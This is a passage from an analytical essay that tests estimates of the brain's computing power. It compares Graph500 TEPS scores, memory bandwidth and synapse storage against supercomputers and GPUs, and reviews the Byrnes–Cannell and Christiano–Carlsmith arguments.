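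It also assumes that the average synapse carries as many spikes per second as the average neuron fires. This is wrong if busy neurons have more synapses than quiet ones. For example, if one neuron has 3,000 synapses and fires twice a second, and another has 1,000 and fires 0.2 times a second, multiplying the averages gives 4,400 synaptic events per second for the pair, but the true number is 6,200. An error of this size is small compared with the twentyfold uncertainty in the firing rate itself.

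Another assumption is that a spike carries about as much information as a traversed edge. A spike could carry more, because its exact timing may matter to the receiving neuron. But doubling the precision of that timing adds only one bit per spike. One of the estimate's authors guessed, without having looked into it, that the information in a spike and in an edge would differ by less than a factor of two.

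A neuron has thousands of links, while the average vertex in the benchmark has 32, but AI Impacts argued that this difference hardly matters. It reasoned that ten connected vertices with ten links each are much like a single vertex with about ninety links to the rest of the graph, so the number of edges matters more than how they are divided among vertices. It also guessed that the work per traversal grows only with the logarithm of the number of edges. Each traversal would then take just 7 percent more work in a brain with 320 trillion synapses than in the graph of 35 trillion edges that NVIDIA used for its record.

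The brain is probably the easier case because many of a neuron's connections run to other neurons nearby, whereas the benchmark scatters a vertex's neighbours at random through the machine's memory. A simulation can keep nearby neurons on the same processor and send fewer signals over the interconnect. AI Impacts noted this but did not adjust for it.

### Edges that the search skips

The rules in the specification by Bader and colleagues also count edges that the program never reads. This undermines the argument that the number of links per vertex hardly matters, which assumes that the program follows every edge.

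Fast programs skip most of the edges. A simple "top-down" search follows every edge from the vertices reached in the last step (the frontier). In the middle of a search, most of these edges lead to vertices already visited, so following them is wasted work. *Distributed-Memory Breadth-First Search on Massive Graphs* (2017) describes the alternative, a "bottom-up" search, in which the program checks the neighbours of each unvisited vertex. As soon as it finds one in the frontier, it records that neighbour as the parent and moves on to the next vertex. A "direction-optimising" search goes top-down at the start and end, when the frontier is small, and bottom-up in the middle.

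If half of a vertex's 32 neighbours are in the frontier, the program will find one after about two checks on average and can ignore the other 30 links. *ButterFly BFS* (2021) reports that a direction-optimising search can avoid 90 percent of the edges. It concludes that TEPS "is not accurate", because the metric represents neither the number of edges traversed nor the number of random memory accesses. Many of the fastest Graph500 programs use direction-optimising search, which works particularly well on the kind of graph the benchmark generates, where a few steps connect almost any two vertices.

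This undermines the claim about links per vertex. If a vertex had 5,000 links and half of its neighbours were in the frontier, the program would still need only about two checks. It would skip thousands of edges, but the benchmark would count them, so the program would be credited with about 150 times as many edges for the same work. *Accelerating Direction-Optimized Breadth First Search on Hybrid Architectures* (2015) also notes that the saving is greatest at vertices with many links. A computer could therefore get a much higher TEPS score on a graph shaped like a brain than on the benchmark's graph, without being any better at delivering spikes.

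A brain simulation cannot take this shortcut. The search needs only one parent per vertex, so it can ignore any other links to that vertex. But a neuron adds up its inputs, and whether it fires can depend on hundreds of them, so a simulation has to deliver them all. The bottom-up method also saves work only when the frontier is a substantial fraction of the graph. At 0.1 to 2 spikes per second, between one neuron in 10,000 and one in 500 fires in any given millisecond. The frontier is similarly small at the start of a search, when even the fastest programs follow every link from it.

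Edges in the search test also lack the strengths and delays of synapses. Because synapses differ in strength, a simulation has to fetch a number for each one and add it to the receiving neuron's voltage. Spikes also take different times to reach different synapses, and a simulation that includes these delays has to store each signal until it is due. Graph500's other test, for shortest paths, is somewhat closer to a brain because it gives each edge a weight, but it uses the weights to find the shortest route to each vertex rather than to add up everything that arrives there.

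The benchmark's graph stays fixed, and the time a program spends arranging it does not affect the TEPS score. Fugaku took 6,788 seconds, nearly two hours, to prepare a graph that it could then search in about 0.7 seconds. Brains form new synapses and lose old ones, so a simulation that included these changes would have to keep rearranging its data while it ran.

### Brains and record machines

The scores have risen since 2014. Fugaku topped the list for the eleventh consecutive time in June 2025, according to RIKEN (2025), the Japanese research institute that operates it. NVIDIA's H100 cluster, in a commercial data centre in Dallas, overtook it that November.

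| | TEPS (trillions) | Vertices (trillions) | Edges (trillions) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sequoia, November 2014 | 23.8 | 2.2 | 35 |
| Fugaku, June 2025 | 204 | 8.8 | 141 |
| 8,192 H100s, November 2025 | 410 | 2.2 | 35 |
| Human brain (AI Impacts) | 18–640 | 0.1 | 180–320 |

In mid-June 2026, Graph 500 still showed the November 2025 list as its latest.

Taken at face value, 410 trillion TEPS is 23 times the low estimate for the brain and 64 percent of the high one. If the winning program skipped 90 percent of the edges, it inspected about 41 trillion per second, still twice the low estimate but only 6 percent of the high one. The same reduction would put Fugaku at 20 trillion, about equal to the low estimate, and Sequoia at 2.4 trillion, well below it. AI Impacts' suggestion in 2015 that a computer might already match the brain therefore depended on counting edges that the computer may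 never have inspected. By late 2025 the claim was better supported, but only if the brain's average firing rate is near the bottom of the range.

None of these machines searched a graph with as many edges as the brain has synapses. Fugaku's graph had 44 to 78 percent as many, and the H100 cluster's had 11 to 20 percent, although that graph had 22 times as many vertices as the brain has neurons.

Some of the progress came from better software. Fugaku scored 139 trillion TEPS on an earlier Graph 500 list. By 2025 its score had risen by 47 percent, with the same number of nodes (the separate computers that make up a supercomputer) and a graph twice as large. Scores per chip vary even more among systems built from H100s. On the June 2025 list, NVIDIA's Eos supercomputer reached about 12 billion TEPS per chip and a 512-node system in Dallas about 31 billion. The November record works out at 50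 billion. NVIDIA attributes the November record partly to new software that lets the chips send messages directly over the network, without going through the servers' ordinary processors. A chip therefore has no fixed TEPS rating comparable to its peak FLOP/s.

### Brain-level TEPS for $100 an hour

AI Impacts also estimated in 2015 that one billion TEPS (one GTEPS) cost $0.26 an hour. At that price, matching the brain's 18,000 to 640,000 GTEPS would cost $4,700 to $170,000 an hour. Sequoia cost roughly $250 million, or about $9,500 an hour over three years, which works out to a similar price of $0.40 per GTEPS-hour.

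The forecast was that this would fall below $100 an hour, a price at which hardware could compete with a well-paid person, in seven to fourteen years. AI Impacts assumed that the TEPS a dollar buys would grow tenfold every four years, though it was fairly unsure of this rate. The low estimate needs a 47-fold fall in price and the high one a 1,700-fold fall:

4 × log10(47) ≈ 6.7 years

4 × log10(1,700) ≈ 12.9 years

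Brain-level TEPS should then have become available for $100 an hour in about 2022 if the low estimate for the brain is right, or should become available at that price in about 2028 if the high estimate is right. The gap between these dates reflects only uncertainty about the brain. Both dates would be later if prices fell more slowly than assumed.

At the 50 GTEPS per chip in NVIDIA's record, matching the low estimate would take 360 H100s, and matching the high one would take about 12,800. To stay under $100 an hour, each H100 would have to cost less than $0.28 an hour for the low estimate and less than one cent for the high one. Over three years of continuous use, $0.28 an hour adds up to about $7,300, which would have to cover the chip and its share of the network, the building and the electricity. The older and much slower V100 alone cost about $10,000 in 2020. So matching even the low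 estimate probably still cost more than $100 an hour in late 2025, three years after the forecast date.

The assumed growth rate also looks too optimistic. A tenfold improvement every four years from May 2015 would have cut the price about 420-fold by November 2025. An H100 delivering 50 GTEPS would then cost three cents an hour, or about $800 over three years. NVIDIA says its run achieved three times the performance per dollar of a comparable top-ten system with about 9,000 nodes, but gives no price for either.

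AI Impacts may have been optimistic partly because scores had been rising very quickly when it made its forecast. The top score grew more than 5,000-fold between the first list in November 2010 and November 2016. Direction-optimising search, which lets a program skip edges, spread during those years, but adopting it gives only a one-time gain. From November 2014 to November 2025 the top score rose 17-fold.

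### Small graphs give a different answer

All of these prices are for graphs with trillions of edges. Graph 500's *November 2025 Green* (2025), a ranking by energy efficiency, lists much better figures for small graphs. Its first entry, a single server called Tianhe-HNU at Hunan University in China, reached 1,845 GTEPS with a listed power use of 83 watts. Ten such servers would match the low estimate for the brain. They would meet the $100 target if each cost less than $10 an hour, or about $260,000 over three years, which is more than enough for a server with 64 processor cores. By this measure, AI Impacts' forecast has come true for the low estimate.

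But the server's graph has only 67 million vertices and 1.07 billion edges. The brain has at least 170,000 times as many synapses as the graph has edges. A list of which vertices have been visited needs one bit per vertex, or about 8 megabytes. That can fit in a large processor's on-chip memory, so many of the scattered lookups that make the benchmark hard don't need external memory, and no signal has to travel to another machine.

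Fugaku's 141 trillion edges were spread over 152,064 nodes, so each node held about 0.93 billion, nearly as many as Tianhe-HNU's entire graph. A Fugaku node also has 48 cores, not many fewer than the Tianhe-HNU server's 64. Yet each node contributed only 1.3 GTEPS, about 1,400 times less than the server. The processors and programs differ, but a gap this large suggests that the main reason is the time spent exchanging data between nodes.

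Enlarging a graph reduces speed much less if the graph stays on one machine. The same efficiency ranking includes a single-node prototype at the National Supercomputer Center in Tianjin, which reached 1,166 GTEPS on a graph of 134 million vertices and 1,055 GTEPS on one eight times as large. That is a loss of about 10 percent, though the programs were not identical. TSUBAME4.0, a Japanese supercomputer, used 128 nodes to search a graph twice the size of the prototype's larger one. It reached 5,362 GTEPS, about five times as much as the prototype, but drew about 2,400 times as much power.

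The brain runs on about 20 watts. That gives it 900 to 32,000 GTEPS per watt, compared with 22 for Tianhe-HNU, the best small-graph server, and 0.014 for the supercomputer TSUBAME4.0. By the low estimate, the brain is 40 times as efficient as Tianhe-HNU and 66,000 times as efficient as TSUBAME4.0.

The large-graph scores are the better guide to simulating a whole brain. Even at one byte per synapse, storing the brain's connections would take at least 60 servers like Tianhe-HNU, which has about 3 terabytes of memory, so spikes would constantly have to cross between machines.

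## How many bytes per second would a brain-sized network have to move?

Estimates of the brain's bandwidth range from about 10^9 to nearly 10^15 bytes per second, mostly because people use the word for two quantities. One is message traffic, the information in the spikes that neurons send each other. The other, which is almost absent in brains, is synapse traffic, the data about synapses that a conventional computer has to fetch from memory to work out what those spikes do.

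### The messages neurons send

Open Philanthropy's *Discussions with Dr. Paul Christiano, Fall 2019-Spring 2020* records an estimate of message traffic that Christiano, then a researcher at OpenAI, gave Carlsmith. One spike looks much like another, so the estimate assumes that the information lies in the timing. Suppose a neuron fires about once a second and the timing matters to the nearest millisecond. The spike can then fall in any of 1,000 milliseconds, and picking out one of them takes

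log2(1,000) ≈ 10 bits

Timing to the nearest microsecond would only double the figure to 20 bits.

At one spike per second, each neuron sends about 10 bits per second. For the whole brain this gives

10^11 neurons × 10 bits/s ÷ 8 bits per byte ≈ 10^11 bytes/s

Christiano's own figure for short-distance communication is also 10^11 bytes per second, though he based it on estimates of the total length of the brain's nerve fibres. By short distance he means a range within which each neuron could reach about ten million others.

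Christiano gives 10^9 bytes per second for communication across the whole brain. About 10^8 axons cross the corpus callosum, the bundle that connects the two halves of the brain. At 10 bits per second each, they carry about 1.25 × 10^8 bytes per second. These axons make up a significant fraction of the length of all axons, so the total for long distances is unlikely to be many times higher. Christiano's figure is eight times the rate for the corpus callosum.

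These figures are less sensitive to the firing rate than a count of synaptic events, because each spike carries more information when spikes are rarer. If a neuron fires once in ten seconds, the spike could fall in any of 10,000 milliseconds, so it carries 13 bits instead of 10. With AI Impacts' range of 0.1 to 2 spikes per second, the short-distance figure comes to between 1.7 × 10^10 and 2.2 × 10^11 bytes per second, a thirteenfold range from a twentyfold range in firing rate. The true figure could be lower, because neurons that tend to fire together send some of the same information.

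The estimate leaves out slower channels, such as chemicals that spread between cells. Christiano expects them to carry less than axons do, given how much energy and volume the brain devotes to axons. It also leaves out signals over very short distances, including those inside a neuron. He thinks there is more of this traffic, but at that scale communication is hard to distinguish from computation. Even multiplication on a chip is, in a sense, mostly moving information around.

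The V100 has a memory bandwidth of about 10^12 bytes per second, ten times Christiano's short-distance figure for the brain. He used this comparison to guess the brain's FLOP/s. But a V100 simulating neurons would spend most of its bandwidth on data that his figure does not include.

### Looking up the synapses

When a simulated neuron fires, the computer has to find out which neurons receive the spike, how strongly it affects them and when it arrives. *Fast Algorithms for Spiking Neural Network Simulation with FPGAs* (2024) describes a typical way to organise the data. The program keeps one long list of synapses, sorted by sending neuron, and an index to it. For each spike it does the following:

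1. It looks up the sending neuron in the index, which shows where that neuron's synapses begin and end in the list.
2. It fetches those entries. Each one gives the receiving neuron, the strength of the synapse and the delay.
3. It adds each strength to the receiving neuron's input for the time step in which the spike is due.

Each entry in this scheme takes 8 bytes: four for the strength, three for the receiving neuron and one for the delay. The entry doesn't store the sending neuron because the index already identifies it. The arithmetic is a single addition per synapse.

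For a whole brain, the middle of Carlsmith's range is 10^14 synaptic events per second, which corresponds to 10^14 synapses that each receive one spike per second. At 1 to 8 bytes per event, the computer has to fetch

10^14 events/s × 1 byte = 10^14 bytes/s

10^14 events/s × 8 bytes = 8 × 10^14 bytes/s

The low figure leaves room for only an 8-bit synaptic strength. It would suit a program that identifies the receiving neuron by an entry's position in memory, as in a matrix.

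With one FLOP per event, the network's arithmetic intensity is between 1/8 and 1 FLOP per byte, far below the roughly 300 that an H100 needs to reach its peak FLOP/s. The network's 10^14 FLOP/s is a tenth of that peak, but its synapse traffic is 30 to 240 times the H100's memory bandwidth.

A simulation of a small piece of cortex shows how far apart the two quantities are. Schöfmann, Finkbeiner and colleagues (2026), in *Fast and Flexible Spiking Network Simulations on Massively Distributed On-Chip Memory Accelerators*, ran a standard model of one square millimetre of cortex, with about 77,000 neurons and 300 million synapses. Over 15 minutes of simulated time the neurons fired 223 million times, or 247,000 times per second. At 10 bits per spike, that is about 310,000 bytes of messages per second. But each spike goes to 3,880 synapses on average, and the program stores 7 bytes for each synapse.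 To keep pace with biology, it has to read

247,000 spikes/s × 3,880 synapses × 7 bytes ≈ 6.7 × 10^9 bytes/s

The synapse traffic is more than 20,000 times the message traffic.

A brain avoids nearly all of this data movement because it stores each synapse's strength in the synapse itself. The strength depends on physical properties of the synapse, such as how much signalling chemical it releases and how many receptors are on the other side. When a spike arrives, those properties determine the response, so no data has to travel to a processor and back. A conventional computer keeps its memory separate from its arithmetic units. Schöfmann and colleagues explain that simulations of simple neurons therefore spend most of their time waiting for data.

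Their remedy partly imitates the brain's arrangement. They used chips on which every processor core has its own on-chip memory, and they spread the synapses over these memories so that each core handles only the ones it stores. The bytes still have to move, but not to and from external memory. The range of 10^14 to 8 × 10^14 bytes per second is thus a requirement for a computer that imitates a brain, not a measurement of anything that flows through a brain. A design like this can meet the requirement with on-chip bandwidth.

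A real program could easily need more. Sorting the list by sender puts each neuron's entries next to each other, so the program uses nearly all of each 64-byte block it fetches. Sorting helps less when the network is spread over many processors, because each processor holds only a few of any neuron's synapses. In the worst case, the program would use only one 8-byte entry per block, and the traffic would rise eightfold to 6.4 × 10^15 bytes per second.

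The neurons themselves also take up bandwidth. *A Unified Intermediate Representation and Execution Architecture* (2026), which describes software for distributed brain simulations, allows 33 bytes for each neuron. If a program read these bytes every millisecond for 10^11 neurons, it would fetch 3.3 × 10^15 bytes per second, several times more than for the synapses. A program can avoid much of this traffic by keeping the neurons' data in on-chip memory, or by calculating several time steps each time it reads the data. Similarly, Christiano suggested to Carlsmith that a program could collect a neuron's inputs for a while and then work out all its spikes at once. The wait must be shorter than the time a spike takes to reach other neurons, since their response may change the neuron's own inputs.

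### Would one gaming chip be enough?

These numbers matter for AI only if an AI has to resemble a brain closely enough to have synapse traffic. Steven Byrnes and Jacob Cannell, who both write about AI and the brain, disagreed about this. In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, Byrnes (2023) asked what hardware could run an AI that does science as well as the mathematician John von Neumann, a few years after people learn how to build one. He concluded that a single gaming PC would probably be enough.

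Byrnes based his estimate of the arithmetic on Carlsmith's, but narrowed the range to between 10^13 and 10^14 synaptic events per second because he considers the higher synapse count and firing rate unlikely. He allowed one FLOP per event. He also expects that software written to do what the brain does, rather than to imitate its neurons, would need far less computation, perhaps by a factor of 100, though he doesn't justify that number. He therefore regards 10^14 FLOP/s as a very conservative upper bound. NVIDIA's RTX 4090, a graphics processor (GPU) for gaming PCs, delivers about that much, 8.3 × 10^13 FLOP/s.

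The GPU's memory bandwidth is 10^12 bytes per second. Cannell had complained in an earlier essay that GPUs of this generation could perform up to 10^15 low-precision operations per second but fetch only about 10^12 bytes per second, a ratio of 1,000 to 1. Byrnes replied that 10^12 bytes per second is plenty, because an adult brain stores perhaps 10 gigabytes of information or less. The GPU could read 10 gigabytes 100 times a second.

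He reached the 10 gigabytes by comparing the brain with GPT-3, a language model OpenAI released in 2020. He guessed that GPT-3 would fit into about 100 gigabytes after compression and holds 100 times as much knowledge of vocabulary, celebrities, insects and so on as any person. A person's share would then take up about 1 gigabyte. He estimated that at least a tenth of the cortex stores this kind of knowledge, so the whole cortex would hold about 10 gigabytes. As a check, he calculated that a person would fill 10 gigabytes by permanently storing 100 bits every second for 25 years, which he thought was rather too much.

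Ten gigabytes spread over 10^14 synapses is only about a thousandth of a bit per synapse. Byrnes finds this believable because synapses calculate as well as store. If a piece of knowledge is used in 1,000 different calculations, the brain may need 1,000 synapses for it. The visual cortex, for example, probably has to learn to detect edges separately for each small patch of the visual field, while a computer can store one edge detector and apply it everywhere. Byrnes also thinks that most memories are dormant at any moment. People often need a hint to remember something, which suggests that the brain does not search its whole store for every thought.

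Cannell answered in the comments. He accepted 10^14 synaptic events per second as the better central estimate, but argued that a GPU cannot perform them at anything like its advertised speed. The RTX 4090 reaches 10^14 FLOP/s or more only when it multiplies dense matrices. A program has two ways to run the brain's sparse network on it:

- It can treat the network as dense. By Cannell's estimate, synapses fill at most a tenth of the possible connections even within a local area of the cortex, so the matrices would have 10^15 entries, mostly zeros. To process them all 100 times a second would take 10^17 FLOP/s.
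- It can fetch only the synapses in use. That takes about 10^14 FLOP/s, but also about one byte per FLOP. The 10^14 bytes per second are 100 times the RTX 4090's bandwidth, so Cannell concludes that the network would need about 100 of these GPUs.

The second calculation is for a single copy of the network. Running many copies in a batch avoids the memory bottleneck for dense matrices, but it helps much less with a sparse network. If each synapse receives at most one spike per second, it is in use in no more than one copy out of 1,000 in any given millisecond. A computer would have to run about 1,000 copies at once before they often needed the same synapse's entry in the same millisecond.

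### Compressed knowledge and efficient circuits

Cannell also anticipated the defence that the brain stores little information. He agreed that its true information content is probably much less than 10^14 bytes, but said this has nothing to do with the size of an efficient circuit. He thinks a circuit can be compact or need little computation, but not both. His example is a computer model of a three-dimensional scene. A small neural network can encode the whole scene, but the computer must use every number in the network to find the colour of a single point. A large lookup table takes much more memory, but lets the computer find the colour in a few steps. Cannell thinks the language areas of the brain and a large language model compute mostly the same thing, the brain with a large, sparse circuit and the model with a small, dense one.

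Byrnes doubted this, because he saw no sign that the brain's bulky storage reduces the arithmetic it has to do. He estimated that GPT-3 needs 3 × 10^11 FLOP to run once forwards and once backwards, and loosely compared this with a person thinking one thought. If a thought takes 0.3 seconds and occupies a tenth of a cortex that performs 10^14 FLOP/s, it requires 3 × 10^12 FLOP, ten times as much. Cannell put GPT-3 closer to 8 × 10^11 FLOP and the brain between 3 × 10^11 and 3 × 10^12, which makes them about equal. In his view, the advantage of the brain's larger circuit is in learning, since people need perhaps a hundredth of the text that GPT-3 needed. The comparison is too rough to settle the question, because nobody knows how much of a thought one run of GPT-3 corresponds to.

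In June 2024 Byrnes raised his limit for the information stored in the brain from 10 gigabytes to 100, after a reader reminded him of Kim Peek, who reportedly memorised at least 9,000 books almost word for word. Byrnes estimated that the text of those books would take up about 3 gigabytes when compressed, but perhaps much more. He also conceded that he had confused the information a brain usefully stores with its capacity to store information. A learner may need much more capacity than its knowledge takes up, to keep track of many possible ideas, most of which turn out to be wrong. He kept his conclusion, partly because he thinks that such learning involves less than 1 percent of synaptic events, but he said that the possibility of a serious bandwidth limit had become one of his specific reasons for doubt.

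Cannell's figure of 10^14 bytes per second follows almost directly from the number of synaptic events, but only for a network that has the brain's sparse wiring and keeps its synapses in external memory. The figure does little to answer Byrnes's question, which is about any program with a brain's abilities. Cannell describes a real trade-off between memory and computation but does not show how large it is for the tasks a brain performs. Byrnes's own estimate relies on guesses about how much a person knows, and a single counterexample changed it tenfold.

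Even if Byrnes is right, memory bandwidth would probably limit his gaming PC more than FLOP/s would. Reading 10 gigabytes 100 times a second would use all of the GPU's bandwidth. If the program performed two operations on each byte, as when a matrix of 8-bit numbers multiplies a single vector, it would need only 2 × 10^12 FLOP/s, about 2 percent of the chip's capacity. To use 10^14 FLOP/s, it would have to perform 100 operations on every byte it read. At his revised limit of 100 gigabytes, the data would not fit in the RTX 4090's 24 gigabytes of memory, and the chip could read that much only ten times a second.

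### How much memory the synapses fill

Memory capacity depends on how many synapses there are, while bandwidth also depends on how often they receive spikes. If every neuron fired half as often, the synapse traffic would halve, but the synapses would take up just as much space. How much space that is depends on what the program stores for each one:

| Stored for each synapse | Bytes | Total for 10^14 synapses (terabytes) |
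| --- | --- | --- |
| Strength at 4.7 bits | 0.6 | 59 |
| Strength at 8 bits | 1 | 100 |
| Strength at 16 bits | 2 | 200 |
| Strength (4 bytes), receiving neuron (2), delay (1) | 7 | 700 |
| Strength (4), receiving neuron (3), delay (1) | 8 | 800 |
| Strength (8), receiving neuron (4), delay (8) | 20 | 2,000 |

The 4.7 bits are the minimum Carlsmith cites for the information in a real synapse. The formats in the last three rows come from Schöfmann and colleagues, *Fast Algorithms*, and *A Unified Intermediate Representation*. Lower precision would shrink these formats somewhat. Schöfmann and colleagues found that 16-bit strengths still gave accurate results, and using them would reduce their format from 7 bytes to 5.

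The connections are harder to compress. Identifying any one of the brain's 86 billion neurons takes a 37-bit number, or nearly 5 bytes. Schöfmann and colleagues need only 2 bytes because each core stores synapses onto a limited group of neurons, and the number only has to identify a neuron within that group. A dense matrix doesn't need these numbers, but it has to store zeros where there is no connection. With Cannell's 10^15 entries at one byte each, it would fill 1,000 terabytes, more than the sparse list at 8 bytes per synapse.

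The index can take more space than the synapses. *A Unified Intermediate Representation and Execution Architecture* calculates the memory needed for a network of about 86 billion neurons and 86 trillion synapses. The synapse entries take up 1,720 terabytes across all machines, and at most about 580 gigabytes on any one machine. But a spike could come from any neuron, so each of the eight processes on a machine keeps an index that covers all 86 billion. Together these indexes take up 5.5 terabytes per machine, nearly ten times as much as the synapses they point to.

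On current chips, memory capacity would run out before bandwidth. An RTX 4090, like an H100, can read its entire memory about 42 times a second. A network whose synapses each receive one spike per second needs to read each synapse's entry only about once a second, so a machine large enough to hold the synapses would in theory have about 40 times the bandwidth they require. The 100 GPUs in Cannell's reply would have enough bandwidth for 10^14 synapses at one byte each, but they could hold only 2.4 of the 100 terabytes. Byrnes mentions that Cannell has elsewhere estimated that training a human-level AI would take about 1,000 GPUs, because of memory rather than arithmetic.

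*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) also names memory capacity and interconnect bandwidth as main hardware bottlenecks for simulating mammalian brains. The two are connected because a network that doesn't fit in one machine's memory has to send spikes between machines. An axon branches to carry one spike to many neurons, but a computer may have to send a separate copy of the spike to every machine that holds a receiving neuron. If each neuron had 1,000 synapses, each on a different machine, Christiano's 10^11 bytes of messages per second would become 10^14.

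Another way to save memory is to calculate synapses instead of storing them, as Izhikevich did. In *CerebroSim*, Feng, Lyu and colleagues (2026) used this method on the LineShine supercomputer to simulate 86 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses. Each of the 18,432 nodes they used has 64 gigabytes of fast memory and 512 gigabytes of slower memory. The fast memory totals about 1,200 terabytes, or 12 bytes per synapse, and would also have to hold the index, the neurons and the spikes in transit. Their program compresses the index and regenerates synapses whenever it needs them, using a procedure that gives the same result every time.

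Computing synapses from a formula instead of storing them reduces the memory capacity and bandwidth needed. It takes more arithmetic, but most computers have arithmetic capacity to spare in such simulations. The method works only if a formula can reproduce the synapses. Learning changes the strengths of a brain's synapses in ways that depend on experience, and a computer would have to store those changes.

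## Can the brain's communication tell us its FLOP/s?

Spikes are easier to count than the computations the brain does with them, so several people have tried to infer the computation from the communication. Carlsmith calls this the communication method. The first step is to estimate how many bytes per second the brain sends over which distances. The second, harder step is to estimate how many FLOP/s would probably be enough for a machine with that much communication. Carlsmith discusses the method only briefly, mostly to encourage further work, and writes that he has not vetted the estimates.

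### How many V100s equal a brain?

Christiano's simplest argument, in Open Philanthropy's notes, is that if two computers are comparable in one respect, such as communication, and nobody can measure how they compare in others, the best guess is that they are comparable in those too, since it would be strange to have a strong view about which is better. Carlsmith adds that good communication is a sign of a good engineer, who presumably designed the rest equally well. Similarly, if all we know about two bakers is that their cheesecake crusts are equally good, we should expect their fillings to be about equally good.

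Christiano applied this to the V100, which has ten times the short-distance bandwidth he estimates for the brain. Its bandwidth to other chips is 300 times his estimate for communication across the whole brain. He reasons that if we knew nothing else about the brain, we might guess that it computes about as much as a V100 or less, which means at most 10^14 FLOP/s.

Christiano compared a chip's memory bandwidth with signals between nearby neurons because the two give access to similar amounts of stored data. A V100 holds about 30 gigabytes. The 10 million neurons within short-distance reach store 18 to 32 gigabytes, assuming one byte per synapse and the synapse counts that AI Impacts uses.

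Carlsmith points out that a full version of the argument would have to include every other quantity we can compare, and he adds memory and power. The table shows how many V100s would equal the brain on each quantity, and how many FLOP/s those V100s would perform together.

| Quantity | Brain | One V100 | V100s needed | Their FLOP/s |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Long-distance communication | 10^9 bytes/s | 3 × 10^11 bytes/s | 1/300 | 3 × 10^11 |
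| Power | 20 watts | 300 watts | 1/15 | 7 × 10^12 |
| Short-distance communication | 10^11 bytes/s | 10^12 bytes/s | 1/10 | 10^13 |
| Memory, at one byte per synapse | 10^14 to 10^15 bytes | 3 × 10^10 bytes | 3,000 to 30,000 | 3 × 10^17 to 3 × 10^18 |

The highest answer is ten million times the lowest, and the argument includes no rule for combining them. The table also casts doubt on whether performance on one measure predicts performance on another. Per watt, the brain and the V100 are about equally good at short-distance communication, at 5 × 10^9 and 3 × 10^9 bytes per second. But the brain stores at least as much as 3,000 V100s, which draw 900 kilowatts, so it stores at least 45,000 times as much per watt. Estimating memory from the communication figures alone would have given a very wrong answer, and estimating FLOP/s from them could be just as wrong.

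Christiano's figures cover only message traffic. A conventional computer imitating the brain would need the memory bandwidth of 100 to 800 V100s for its synapse traffic, and that many V100s perform 10^16 to 8 × 10^16 FLOP/s. Using synapse traffic instead of message traffic therefore changes the FLOP/s estimate by a factor of at least a thousand.

### Does a fixed ratio connect TEPS and FLOP/s?

In *The cost of TEPS*, AI Impacts looked for a ratio of TEPS to FLOP/s that holds across computers in general. It took the eight machines with the highest Graph500 scores at the time, all of which were also on the TOP500 list, and divided each machine's TEPS by its Linpack score. Many of them had run Graph500 on only some of their cores, so AI Impacts scaled down their Linpack scores in proportion. China's Tianhe-2, for example, had used only 6 percent of its cores, and without the adjustment its ratio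 would have been about 17 times lower.

The eight machines achieved around 1 to 2 GTEPS per teraFLOP/s, with a median of 1.9 and a mean of 1.7. Dividing the TEPS estimate for the brain by the median gives

low estimate: 18,000 GTEPS ÷ 1.9 ≈ 9,500 teraFLOP/s ≈ 10^16 FLOP/s

high estimate: 640,000 GTEPS ÷ 1.9 ≈ 337,000 teraFLOP/s ≈ 3.4 × 10^17 FLOP/s

AI Impacts publishes this as 0.9 to 33.7 × 10^16 FLOP/s, and says it has not investigated whether the brain's ratio is likely to resemble a computer's.

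The agreement among the eight machines is less impressive than it looks, because several of them had the same design and so would naturally have similar ratios. IBM's Blue Gene/Q dominated the top of the Graph500 list, and three of the five machines for which AI Impacts found prices were of this type. On a later Graph500 list, five Blue Gene/Q installations of the same size, including one from AI Impacts' sample, all scored 1,427 GTEPS. AI Impacts also acknowledged that picking machines from the top of the list may have biased the ratio slightly, presumably upwards. As a check on smaller hardware, it looked at one graphics chip and found about 1 GTEPS per teraFLOP/s.

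For later machines, the same calculation can use TOP500's FLOP/s figures, which are of the same kind because they are all achieved speeds in 64-bit arithmetic. The table below takes Fugaku's Linpack score from TOP500's *Highlights* (2026) and those of Frontier and Aurora from TOP500 (2025). The scores for the H100 systems are estimates that assume the same Linpack speed per core as Eagle, a Microsoft machine with H100s. TOP500 (2024) lists Eagle at 561 petaFLOP/s on 2.07 million cores. The core count for the record run with 8,192 H100s is also an estimate, twice that of the 4,096-chip system in Dallas.

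| Machine | TEPS (trillions) | Linpack for the cores used (petaFLOP/s) | GTEPS per teraFLOP/s | Brain's FLOP/s at this ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 8,192 H100s, Dallas | 410 | 328 | 1.25 | 1.4 × 10^16 to 5.1 × 10^17 |
| 4,096 H100s, Dallas | 127 | 164 | 0.77 | 2.3 × 10^16 to 8.3 × 10^17 |
| Fugaku | 204 | 423 | 0.48 | 3.7 × 10^16 to 1.3 × 10^18 |
| Eos (H100s) | 39 | 132 | 0.30 | 6.1 × 10^16 to 2.2 × 10^18 |
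| MareNostrum 5 (H100s) | 16 | 184 | 0.09 | 2.1 × 10^17 to 7.5 × 10^18 |
| Aurora | 69 | 1,012 | 0.07 | 2.6 × 10^17 to 9.3 × 10^18 |
| Frontier | 30 | 1,303 | 0.02 | 7.9 × 10^17 to 2.8 × 10^19 |

Aurora's ratio uses the Linpack score for the whole machine, because the two lists count its cores differently. If Graph500 ran on only part of the machine, the true ratio is somewhat higher.

The ratio has not stayed constant. Only the record run falls within AI Impacts' range of 1 to 2, and its ratio is about 55 times Frontier's. Even the systems with H100s differ by a factor of 15, so the chip does not determine the ratio. Fugaku's ratio has roughly doubled without new processors. It scored only 103 trillion TEPS in November 2020, according to Graph500 (2020). The K computer, Fugaku's predecessor and one of AI Impacts' eight machines, also improved. It scored 19,585 GTEPS in the sample, and ChannelDrive's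 *Fujitsu RIKEN win international accolades with supercomputer Fugaku* suggests it had reached 31,303 by the time Fugaku overtook it.

The ratio also depends on the precision of the arithmetic. The peak speed of 8,192 H100s in dense 16-bit arithmetic is about 8,100 petaFLOP/s, which lowers the ratio for the record run from 1.25 to 0.05. At 8 bits, which Carlsmith guesses is adequate for synaptic transmission, the ratio would be about 0.025, and the estimate for the brain would be 50 times higher than in the table. Part of the drop comes from using peak instead of achieved speeds, but most of it comes from the lower precision.

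Even a stable ratio would be hard to apply to the brain. Converting at 1.9 GTEPS per teraFLOP/s means allowing about 530 FLOP per synaptic event, and using Frontier's ratio would mean allowing 44,000. Carlsmith allows 1 to 100 for transmission, based on what a synapse does. The conversion replaces his estimate with a number that reflects how engineers built certain supercomputers and how well programmers tuned a graph search.

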